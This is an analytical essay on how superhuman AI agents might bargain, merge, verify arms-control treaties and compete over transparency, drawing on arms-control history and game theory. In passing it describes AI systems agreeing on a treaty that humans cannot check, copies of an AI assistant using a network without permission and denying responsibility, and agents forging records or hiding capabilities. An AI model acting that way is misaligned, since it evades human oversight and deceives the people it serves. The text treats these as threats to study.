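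One practical test of whether the parties are still separate agents is whether each can leave and take its resources with it. If A can leave, it can also use its withdrawal to start an arms race, and if it can't, it has accepted a ruler. A and B could try to keep control of their enforcer by requiring both of them to approve each punishment, but then a cheater could veto its own punishment. With three or more parties, a majority could decide, though it could also turn the enforcer against the others.

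Outsiders have even less protection. A merged goal gives weight to a third agent, C, only as far as A or B already cared about C. If A, B and C each hold 1,000 units and A and B merge, C faces an agent twice its size. C could ask to join, but on worse terms than before. Like the declining states in Fearon's account, C might attack while the merger is still in progress. A and B could avoid this by inviting C from the start, though the negotiation would be harder.

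People could be outsiders too. Hanson hoped that AI systems would protect human property because they would need the same laws among themselves. Dai replied that systems able to merge would not need those laws. He also thought that a system its developers can correct or shut down would have difficulty merging with one that nobody can control in this way, so the systems most firmly under human control might be left out. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, many world leaders accept Consensus-1 partly because they believe the treaty is much narrower than it is. They have no part in designing Consensus-1 and cannot check what the three systems have built. Elara-3 later helps overthrow the authoritarian governments among theirs.

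## Which verification problems of human arms control would remain

Agents that don't merge would still have to check each other's compliance, and states have decades of experience with how such checks fail. Whether superhuman agents would avoid a particular problem depends on its cause.

Some verification problems would remain because their causes are physical. For example, nuclear tests consumed large amounts of American plutonium and uranium, and no agent, however intelligent, can now weigh what was in the bombs.

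Other problems come from conflicting interests. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, the former US defence official David Trachtenberg (2025) argues that no treaty can reconcile the United States with Russia and China, because they want to overturn the international order that it wants to preserve. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when it is least needed. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain, for example, but doesn't need them. "Must fail" is too strong, because rivals with opposed aims can still gain by avoiding the damage of a fight, as Fearon showed. But if a party would rather have the weapons, better inspections won't help, and greater intelligence won't change its preference.

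Problems caused by the limits of human skill are the most likely to disappear. Inspectors took several years to measure the uranium in South Africa's nuclear waste, and a more capable agent might need days. But greater skill solves these problems only when both sides want the truth, because it also helps a side that is hiding something.

Elections, rival ministries and slow international committees also hinder arms control among humans. AI agents might do without such institutions or design better ones. This is less certain, because an agent made up of a million copies could have factions, and any large group of agents would need some way to make decisions.

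### Telling military from civilian uses

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties of the technology. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, an inspector checking one weapon will also see much else.

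| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

Satellites show how both properties can prevent an agreement. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that they would never use it to attack satellites, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban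 was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because they reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors but did not mention any wider military risk.

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. In the five cases where a technology had many uses and those uses were hard to tell apart, they found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves, and other explanations are often possible. For example, Vaynman's earlier work with Coe credits satellites with making the 1972 missile limits possible,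 while she and Volpe stress that the Soviets had begun to put missiles in silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. The satellites and silos came into use in the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

They place AI in the worst category because any sign of what a system is for would be hidden in its code, and because states will use AI in nearly everything they want to keep secret. Superhuman agents would probably make this worse. Converting a civilian factory to military use takes months, but a computer could switch from planning a harvest to planning an invasion in a second.

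Agents could make some equipment easier to recognise. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards such as distinct hardware for military AI. Agents might similarly run their factories on controllers that can't do anything else, but they would still need general-purpose computers for tasks they couldn't foresee.

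A cap on total computing power avoids much of the problem because inspectors only have to count machines. But it also makes the agents give up peaceful uses, which may be most of what they wanted the machines for.

### Starting inventories

A cap also needs a reliable starting count. After the Cold War, Russia's atomic energy minister said the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads, 12,000 more than outsiders generally believed. He also put the stock of highly enriched uranium at more than twice the usual estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*.

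The size of the world's stock of highly enriched uranium was still very uncertain decades later. *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* (Podvig, Diakov and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 1,370 tons at the end of 2014, give or take 125 tons. Most of the uncertainty was about Russia's stock. At 25 kilograms a bomb, 125 tons would be enough for 5,000 bombs.

Even an honest owner may not know what it has. In 2009 the United States had 2.4 tons less plutonium than its records showed. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* points out that the missing plutonium may never have existed, because early measurements were poor. Britain had 0.22 tons more highly enriched uranium than its records could explain. The Soviet Union had no proper inventory system for more than 20 years, according to an expert quoted in The Moscow Times'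 *Experts: More Nuclear Caches Possible*.

South Africa was about as good a case as inspectors could hope for, because it had dismantled its few bombs and was cooperating. IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plants' records to work out how much bomb material South Africa should have made. But nobody knew exactly how much useful uranium had ended up in the waste, which left an uncertainty of 526 kilograms, roughly 20 bombs' worth. The gap between the expected and measured stocks was less than a fifth of that uncertainty. In 1993 the inspectors found the declaration consistent with the records, but they couldn't strictly rule out a hidden stock. They said they had accounted for all the material only later, after measuring the waste properly. According to an account from PNNL, a US government laboratory, even the first check was possible only because the South Africans had broken their own rules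 by keeping 15 years of operating records.

In 1992 North Korea falsely told inspectors that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once. The plutonium it presented contained 2.4 per cent plutonium-240, but the plutonium in the waste contained about 2.25 per cent, so some of the waste had to come from another batch. The inspectors could tell that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared, but not how much.

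Superhuman agents would probably clear up most honest confusion. They could keep complete records from the start, measure old waste quickly and notice far more mismatches like North Korea's. But a dishonest agent could forge its records. Podvig and colleagues note that most removals leave no evidence, although production often does. If A says it melted down 300 processors years ago, the metal may not show whether there were 300 or 200. Cheating may also require little forgery. According to the National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the most straightforward method is to move some existing weapons to a secret site and leave them out of the declaration.

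Podvig suggests a partial solution called deferred verification. A state would declare how much material is in its active weapons but keep inspectors away from them. Inspectors would check that nothing entered this closed part of the stock and measure everything that left. Once it was empty, they could compare the total removed with the original declaration.

Two agents could do the same with their most sensitive machines. If A declared 400 machines in the closed area and B had seen 150 leave, 250 should remain. But B might have to wait years to find out whether the declared number was true, and would learn nothing about machines that were never there. An early agreement would help, because the agents would have less history to reconstruct.

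### Disputed violations

Parties with the same facts can still disagree about whether someone broke the rules. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia accuses the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also notes that Russia alleged American violations when it suspended New START.

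Superhuman agents could write much clearer terms than human diplomats do. They could define a violation with a program that takes agreed measurements and returns yes or no, and test the program on millions of hypothetical disputes before signing. That would deal with bad drafting. But diplomats also leave terms vague on purpose when they can't agree on anything more precise, and agents with the same disagreement would have to resolve it or leave the subject out of the agreement.

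Precise terms can also cause disputes, because they leave loopholes. If agent A builds computers that fall outside the treaty's definition of a chip, agent B will say this violates the treaty's purpose, and A will say it has followed the wording. An agent that already wants to leave may also look for a violation as an excuse. Disputes would probably be rarer than among states, but the remaining ones would be about what the parties wanted.

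### Accusing a cheat without revealing how you know

Even when B is sure that A has cheated, it may prefer to say nothing, because proving the violation could help others evade detection. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves as evidence of war crimes. Serbian leaders learned what the drones could see, and went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. An accuser can leave out the sensitive details, but this makes the accusation less believable.

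One remedy is an institution that examines evidence in confidence and publishes only its conclusion. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted procedures to protect confidential evidence, and the United States then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer undeclared nuclear facilities. Few countries have pursued nuclear weapons, so this finding is based on a small number of cases.

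AI agents might handle secret evidence better than any human office. An isolated AI inspector could judge B's evidence and then have its memory erased, so no official could leak B's methods. If A and B are the only parties, B may not need to convince anyone else before it responds.

But the accusation itself reveals something. Suppose A has ten hidden sites, five that communicate by radio and five by buried cable. B exposes four of them, and all four use radio. If B were equally likely to find any site, the chance of this would be

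5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 ≈ 0.024.

A will therefore suspect that B can intercept its radio signals, and will switch the remaining site to cable. B could hide its method by exposing fewer sites, but it would then have to tolerate violations it knew about. Superhuman agents would be better at hiding their methods and at guessing each other's.

Secrecy also gives accusers power. Carnegie and Carson warn that states can choose which intelligence to hand over, and so influence whom the institution investigates. An agent could use an honest judge in the same way, by reporting its enemies' violations but not its friends'.

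### Outsiders and new agents

A treaty doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and India and Pakistan carried out their first nuclear tests after it came into force. Threats from outsiders can also lead a party to leave a treaty. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, its agreement with Moscow to limit missile defences. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states", none of which was a party to it.

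New states are rare and usually need years to build nuclear weapons. A new AI agent might need only a copy of a program and some hardware. Suppose A and B each keep to a cap of 1,000 units, and a newcomer with 100 units doubles its holdings every month. It will overtake them both in a little over three months, or sooner if the cap is lower.

A and B could control the supply of chips, or require newcomers to join the treaty before buying any. They could also let their cap rise with the holdings of the largest outsider. That would give them less reason to abandon the treaty, but they would have to agree on how many chips the outsider had, with no right to inspect it. A could create an outsider in secret as an excuse to raise the cap. Greater intelligence is more likely to worsen the problem of outsiders than to solve it, because it makes newcomers both easier to create and more dangerous.

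### Leaving the agreement

Finke surveyed the termination rules of eight international agreements, including arms treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None sets out conditions under which the whole agreement ends because it has achieved its purpose. The rules mostly cover countries that want to leave before then. Several arms treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and announced it again in 2003. Many members still don't recognise that it left.

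The notice period for withdrawal should be short enough for a member to react to an outsider, but long enough for the remaining members to prepare for another's departure. For an agreement on AI between states, Finke recommends four months, because the fastest large AI data centre took about that long to build. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months in their draft treaty. During that time, a departing state would have to help the others certify that it couldn't build dangerous AI after leaving. If it tried to do so anyway, they could still act against it.

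Among fast-growing agents, there may be no notice period for withdrawal that suits every party. If an outsider could overtake party A in one month, and party B needed two months to prepare for A's departure, any period would be too long for A or too short for B.

Superhuman agents could anticipate more events than human negotiators and specify in the treaty what would happen in each case. They might also renegotiate in seconds. If they can prove that their programs will obey the treaty, they could even remove the option to leave. But an agent would take a great risk by binding itself permanently before it knew what it might discover or who its future rivals would be. Each agent may also want to be able to leave while the other cannot. Whether exit becomes easier to manage therefore depends mostly on whether agents can make binding commitments that still allow for surprises.

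### Copies and divided agents

France is clearly one party to a treaty, but it may not be obvious whether a group of AI agents is one party or several. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household AI assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult AI systems from other companies, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI investigates months later, some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody claims the system that approved the connection.

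Arbel and colleagues write about human law, but the same confusion would weaken a treaty. If B catches a copy of A building weapons, A can say that the copy acted on its own. This might be true, because two copies can develop different goals after years of separate experience. States have sometimes used militias and front companies to deny responsibility, but Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new copy of an AI system is millions of times easier than creating a fake company or stealing a person's identity.

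One proposal would identify AI agents by what they own. Each group of AI systems would run a human-owned company that held the group's money and computing power. The company could act only with a secure digital certificate. AI managers would avoid sharing the certificate with systems that had other goals, since those systems could waste or steal the company's resources. Companies that shared it with the wrong systems would run out of money. Over time, each surviving company should therefore behave like a single agent with consistent goals, though nobody has tested this prediction.

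The idea suits a resource cap, because inspectors have to count resources anyway. A treaty could define a party as whatever controls a given pool of resources, however many programs are involved. But these companies depend on courts that ignore transactions without a certificate. Agents with no court above them could only refuse to deal with anyone who lacked a certificate. Copies of one agent could also control two separately certified pools and secretly work together.

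Such copies would be hard to detect by their behaviour. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent keeps its declared values and commitments when it runs on a different model. By the paper's own account, the benchmark doesn't test whether two running systems act for the same party. Secret partners could also deliberately behave differently from each other.

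The agents would also need rules for what happens when one of them divides. When the Soviet Union broke up, it left plutonium from nuclear tests in Kazakhstan. Three countries worked together to secure it, but nobody declared it to the IAEA, and it apparently appears in no country's inventory. An agent might divide every day, far more often than states break up. A treaty could require that an agent's allowance be split among its parts and that every part remain bound by the treaty. It would still need a way to handle a part that denied ever having belonged to the original agent.

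### Unfamiliar minds and missing informers

Even people with much in common can misread each other's reasons for signing a treaty. Trachtenberg writes that American officials thought the ABM Treaty showed that both countries believed they were safer if neither could defend itself against a nuclear attack. The largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to attack American weapons came after the treaty. He infers that the Soviets had never shared this belief, although they may have had other reasons for the build-up.

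AI agents with separate origins might have even less in common. They could lack any shared sense of when a warning is serious or which violations are too small to matter. They might make up for this by studying each other far more thoroughly than diplomats can, but the minds they studied would also be much more complicated. No evidence yet shows which effect would be larger.

AI agents would also lose some accidental sources of information. Human arms control has relied on people who changed sides, such as Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, or broke rules, such as the South Africans who kept their records. Changes of government have also helped. A Russian minister revealed the size of the Soviet arsenal, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. An agent with stable goals would have no new government to disclose its secrets, and no voters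 in front of whom other parties to the agreement could embarrass it.

A treaty could offer any copy that reported a violation a reward, perhaps a share of the hidden resources. A copy whose goals had drifted from the cheating agent's might accept, so an agent planning to cheat would keep its copies as alike as possible. Having no public could have one advantage, since an agent would never have to reject a good deal to avoid looking weak to voters.

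The table gives the most likely effect of superhuman ability on each problem.

| Problem | Main cause | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Physics and interests | Worsens | The same computer can switch from peaceful to military work at once |
| Starting inventories | Physics and interests | Persists | Better records end honest confusion, but some of the past leaves no evidence |
| Disputed violations | Skill and interests | Eases | Agents can write clearer terms, though they may still want different things |
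| Revealing how one detected cheating | Institutions and interests | Eases | A sealed judge can protect the evidence, but an accusation still gives hints |
| Outsiders and new agents | Interests | Worsens | Newcomers are easier to create and may grow quickly |
| Exit and changed circumstances | Interests | Unknown | It depends on whether agents can bind themselves and still allow for surprises |
| Copies and divided agents | The nature of software | Worsens | Agents can multiply, divide and deny responsibility far more easily than states |
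| Unfamiliar minds | Different origins | Unknown | Agents would study each other better but might have less in common |
| Missing informers and publics | Stable goals and identical copies | Worsens | Fewer insiders would have a reason to reveal the truth |

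## Whether transparency calms competition or sharpens it

Superhuman agents might overcome some of these problems and learn far more about each other than states ever have, but this might not make them safer. A disclosure can lead a rival to stop arming or show it where to strike, depending on what the disclosure reveals.

Agent A could be open with agent B about four things. Its holdings are what it has, such as 1,000 units of computing power. Its capabilities are what it can do with them, for instance whether it could disable B's defences in an hour. Its intentions are what it wants and plans. Its commitments are what it has bound itself to do, even if it later wants something else.

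Knowing what weapons a rival holds doesn't always reveal how capable they are. During the Cold War, Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and aerials on deck, while American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, repeats the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that the Soviet ships looked more formidable although the American ones were better.

### How openness can calm a rivalry

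Openness about holdings reduces the need to plan for the worst. Suppose A and B each hold 1,000 units, can estimate the other's holdings only to within 40 per cent, and build enough to match the highest possible figure. A might have 1,400, so B builds up to 1,400. B might then have 1,960, so A builds up to that, and B in turn builds up to 2,744. If inspections cut the error to 5 per cent, the same three steps take them only to 1,158.

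Openness about strength can prevent fights that both sides expect to win. Clifton describes an argument that agents may prove their strength voluntarily. Suppose strength runs from 1 to 10 and a rival assumes that a silent agent is average, at 5.5. An agent of strength 10 then does better by proving it. Once the tens have done so, the average among silent agents falls to 5, so the nines prove their strength too, and so on down the scale. The argument can fail if the proof also exposes a weak point, because a strong agent may then prefer to stay silent.

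Openness can also reward restraint. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can pay to simulate another and learn exactly what it will do. In their main example, Alice can let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the system is honest, it makes $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share. It could instead steal all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice leaves her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

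If Alice can simulate the system for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which they usually cooperate:

- Bobble's system steals 7 per cent of the time. A simulation then saves Alice 0.07 × $100,000 on average, exactly what it costs.
- Alice simulates the system five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Stealing earns Bobble $150,000 ÷ 6 = $25,000 on average, the same as honesty.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation cost only $1,000, Bobble would steal 1 per cent of the time and Alice would check as often as before. But the old outcome, in which Alice expects theft and walks away, is still an equilibrium.

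The researchers proved that simulation can improve the outcome for both players whenever it uses few enough resources and the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. It can also help in a Stag Hunt, where each agent would keep to the cap if it were sure the other would. If one player is paid to simulate the other, the equilibrium in which both exceed the cap disappears.

This result depends on Alice learning what the system will do, not just how likely it is to do it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. Each side earns $20,000 if the robot is honest, and Alice loses everything if it steals. The robot decides using a random number that she can't predict.

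Once Alice has paid to simulate the robot, she will trust it if it is honest at least 83.3 per cent of the time, the point at which she breaks even on average before counting the cost of simulation. Bob has no reason to send a more honest robot, so she can't recover that cost and walks away. Simulation can help again if she has a safer option, such as trusting the robot with less, because Bob then has to send one that is honest about 88 per cent of the time to win her full trust. An agent under a resource cap might likewise comply just often enough to keep its rival in the treaty, unless the rival could respond by trusting it a little less.

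### When seeing more does harm

Openness can show a rival where to strike. Suppose A hides ten retaliation sites among 1,000 possible places, and B can hit 50 places in a surprise attack. If B strikes blindly, it destroys half a site on average. If A reveals the locations, B can destroy all ten and have 40 strikes left. This is close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues proved that being simulated never helps a player in such games.

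Simulation can even harm both players. In another of their examples, two players can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second player then protects its money with a four-letter password. If the first player tried to guess the password, it would almost certainly fail, because there are 456,976 possibilities, and it would go to jail. But if the first player can easily simulate the second, it can learn the password and steal the money. The second player foresees this and refuses to start the business. Simulation would be safer if it revealed only that the second player chooses passwords at random. The 2024 paper proves that this less revealing kind of simulation is sometimes better overall.

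Openness about capabilities can also reveal that power is about to shift. In the earlier $100 dispute, a fight costs each side $20 and is worth $30 to each. Suppose they plan to settle next year, after a discovery raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. A fight will then be worth nothing to B, so A can offer B almost nothing. If B learns today that the discovery is coming, it does better by attacking at once.

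A could prevent this by binding itself to give B $40 next year, which would leave A with $60. Clifton suggests this kind of compensation, or a commitment by the rising side not to become much stronger. But A could get nearly $100 by keeping its discovery secret. A therefore has a reason to avoid both the disclosure and the commitment that would make it safe.

Credible commitments can also make threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls them "dual-use", because they help agents cooperate but enable extortion and brinkmanship. Suppose A threatens to destroy a power station worth 50 to B unless B hands over 30. Carrying out the threat would cost A 10, so B can normally dismiss it as a bluff. If A shows B a program that will carry out the threat automatically, B does better by paying.

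### Why a little more credibility could make things worse

Clifton warns that small gains in credibility could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect credibility would end them. Agents might make more threats if others were somewhat more likely to believe those threats, and then have to carry out the ones that failed. He says some unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this.

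The power station example shows how this could happen. Let *v* be the chance that B can confirm that A's threat is binding. B pays if it can confirm this and otherwise refuses, to avoid rewarding bluffs. A's average gain from making a binding threat is 30*v* − 10(1 − *v*), which is positive if *v* is above 0.25. The two agents lose a total of 60 each time A carries out a threat.

| Chance that B can confirm the threat | Does A threaten? | Threats carried out | Average damage to both |
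|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | None | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 70% | 42 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 40% | 24 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 10% | 6 |
| 1 | Yes | None | 0 |

Raising credibility slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3, increases the damage from 0 to 42. Perfect credibility prevents the damage, but B then has to give up 30 every time. The example assumes that B always refuses when it is unsure. If B reasoned that A had little to gain from bluffing, it might give in more often and suffer less damage.

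### The race to commit first

Being able to see a rival's choice can be a disadvantage. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with the following game, in which B can simulate A. B's payoffs are listed first.

| | A plays left | A plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **B plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **B plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 more from playing left than right, whatever B does. Without simulation, A plays left and B plays down, so A gets 1 and B gets 2. But if A expects B to simulate it, A can play right, knowing that B will respond with up. A then gets 2 and B gets 1. B can be worse off in this way even if simulation is free and voluntary.

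In a commitment race, agents compete for the advantage of committing first. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Suppose the resource is 100 units and a fight would leave each side with 20.

1. If A commits first and B sees this in time, B does best by accepting 40.
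2. A gets 60 instead of the 50 it would get from an even split, so both agents want to commit first.
3. If both commit before seeing the other's commitment, their demands add up to 120. Neither successor can back down, and each side gets 20.

If two agents each committed at a random moment during a day, and verification took an hour, they would clash about 8 per cent of the time. But agents in a race would both commit as early as they could, which makes a clash much more likely. They might also commit before thinking carefully about what to demand.

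Each agent could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. The Center points out that an agent may refuse, because a rival that knows the agent will back down has a reason to demand more.

B could instead make early commitments unprofitable. If it thinks an even split is fair, it could accept a demand for 60 slightly less than 75 per cent of the time and otherwise fight. A would then average slightly less than 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. This deters A only if A learns of B's policy before committing. If A has already committed, they fight about a quarter of the time.

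*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one agent can make alone from those that need the consent of several. A commitment that takes effect only when both agents approve can't trap them in incompatible demands. But an agent that hopes to win by committing first has a reason to act alone, and its rival would have to find out in time to avoid making an incompatible commitment.

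### What states choose to reveal

States must also decide how much of their strength to show. Revealing a weapon can impress a rival, but it may also help the rival find a countermeasure. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if they doubt that the rival can counter it. Their main case is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War. Holmes adds that a state can sometimes reveal what a weapon can do while keeping the technical details secret.

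This suggests that AI agents would hide some of their most dangerous capabilities. If A knows of a flaw in B's defensive software, revealing it would let B fix it. A would be more willing to reveal a large stock of ordinary weapons, which B could not neutralise so easily.

States sometimes reveal capabilities to pressure a rival. An article in War on the Rocks says that the United States did this successfully with its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft. Such disclosures can make an adversary doubt its own forces and waste resources. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, says that states may also reveal secret capabilities during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

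Voluntary disclosure is a poor guide to a rival's overall strength because the rival chooses what to show. An inspection is more informative if the inspector chooses what to examine.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will disable a rival's AI project if it threatens to give that rival overwhelming power. The paper calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and escalate to destroying data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat of sabotage alone might persuade states to hold back, but that this would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) likewise stresses that rivals must be able to detect dangerous progress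 and stop it in time.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states could see each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. A country that stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service might appear to be racing ahead, while a better algorithm might go unnoticed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress might also be too fast, or spread across too many laboratories, for rivals to follow.

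Arnold also warns that monitoring a rival could make the race worse. Spies who monitor a project can steal its secrets, and a leading state has a reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. If each side fears the other is about to attack, either may attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They want to reduce the dangers through verification, talks and agreed steps of escalation, and think a secret, heavily defended race would be more likely to cause panic. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

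In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that this kind of sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development by at least six months. Even then, he thinks lasting stability would depend on verification. He suggests that people who favour MAIM avoid giving AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the projects are doing. Between AI agents this would be dangerous, because a security gap that lets B monitor A could also let B, or a third agent, attack A.

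Better information can reduce attacks or increase them. Suppose B would lose 100 if A overtook it and 20 if it sabotaged A, and sabotage always works. B will attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that A is about to overtake it. If the chance is 25 per cent and B can't learn more, it always attacks, and three quarters of its attacks are mistakes. With perfect information, it attacks a quarter of the time. But if the chance is 10 per cent, B never attacks without more information and attacks a tenth of the time with it. Openness therefore prevents the most attacks between agents that already distrust each other. It may also discourage A from trying to overtake B, which this calculation leaves out.

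### Mutual and gradual disclosure

Some of these dangers arise because only one side is open. If A discloses its holdings and B does not, A must still plan for the worst, but neither has to if both disclose. When both can read each other's programs, each can also make its restraint conditional on the other's.

Mutual disclosure can make things worse when it reveals targets. If two agents reveal their hidden sites to each other, either could disarm the other by attacking first. They could reveal one site at a time, so that an early betrayal would do the victim little harm, but each would have fewer hidden sites left for retaliation as they continued. They might do better to stop while each could still survive an attack, although a hidden reserve would make a resource cap harder to verify.

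The timing of disclosure matters too. In the example of the coming power shift, A should commit to giving B $40 before revealing its discovery, because B is tempted to attack as soon as it learns of the discovery. Programs that disclose a secret only to a party already bound not to misuse it could enforce this order.

### Making failed bargains less destructive

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none worse off, whatever their original strategies. It reduces the damage if A and B fail to agree, rather than requiring them to agree on a fair split.

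One method is to simulate the conflict. Suppose A and B have each demanded 60 of 100 units, and a real fight would leave each with 20 on average. They could agree in advance to simulate the fight and honour the result. If the simulated winner takes all 100 units and each side has an even chance of winning, each gets 50 on average without having to lower its demand.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how programs that read each other's code could do something similar:

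1. Each program checks whether the other is willing to renegotiate. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If both are willing, they work out what their original strategies would do.
3. If the result would be wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out.
4. If their proposals differ, they follow their original strategies.

In one example, two AI assistants choose from three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses those payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, they don't meet and both get 0. This can happen when each insists on its favourite time because it expects the other to give way. Programs willing to renegotiate could then choose the third time, and each would get 1 instead of 0.

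The agents might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee itself the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this is 1. An assistant gains nothing by provoking a disagreement to get that 1, because it would also get 1 by accepting the other's favourite time. But the guarantee is weak in some disputes. If one efficient outcome gives A everything, B is guaranteed only what it gets in that outcome, which may be 0.

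Another method uses surrogate goals to deflect threats. B could build a successor that also dislikes some harmless event, such as A simulating clouds. The successor would be as likely to give in to a threat to simulate clouds as to an equally credible threat against its power station. If simulating clouds were slightly easier for A than destroying the power station, A would prefer to make the harmless threat. In the earlier table, this would reduce the average damage from 24 to about 4 when B can confirm 60 per cent of threats. The difference in difficulty has to be small, because threats that were much easier to carry out would encourage A to make more of them.

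### What these improvements require

Making conflict less destructive could encourage agents to demand more. If a failed bargain leads to a simulated fight worth 50 instead of a real one worth 20, A risks less by demanding 90. B may therefore take part only if A's demand is the same as if B had refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this participation independence. Some researchers favour a stricter condition, under which A's demand must also be the same as if A had known in advance that B would refuse.

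To check either condition, B may need to know what A would have done in circumstances that never occurred. This requires a much deeper understanding of A than counting its machines does. The Center hopes that surrogate goals might avoid some of this difficulty, because B may need to verify only that A has changed its successor's goals and given the successor full control.

The existing proofs also assume that agents choose their programs independently and don't expect rivals to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument may survive if one agent commits first, but the Center has not fully checked this. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, so an agent that rushed to win a commitment race could lose the chance to use them.

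Even a successful safe Pareto improvement would not remove the advantage of committing first. If A locks in a demand for 60 and B sees it in time, B still accepts 40, so there is no failed bargain to improve.

### Which conditions favour calm

The effect of transparency depends on what the agents reveal and on what they can do with the information.

| What an agent reveals | More likely to calm competition if | More likely to sharpen competition if |
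|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Both sides disclose totals and keep enough protected forces to survive an attack | The disclosure shows where those forces are |
| Capabilities | The balance of power is stable and the agents might otherwise misjudge it | One side is about to become much stronger |
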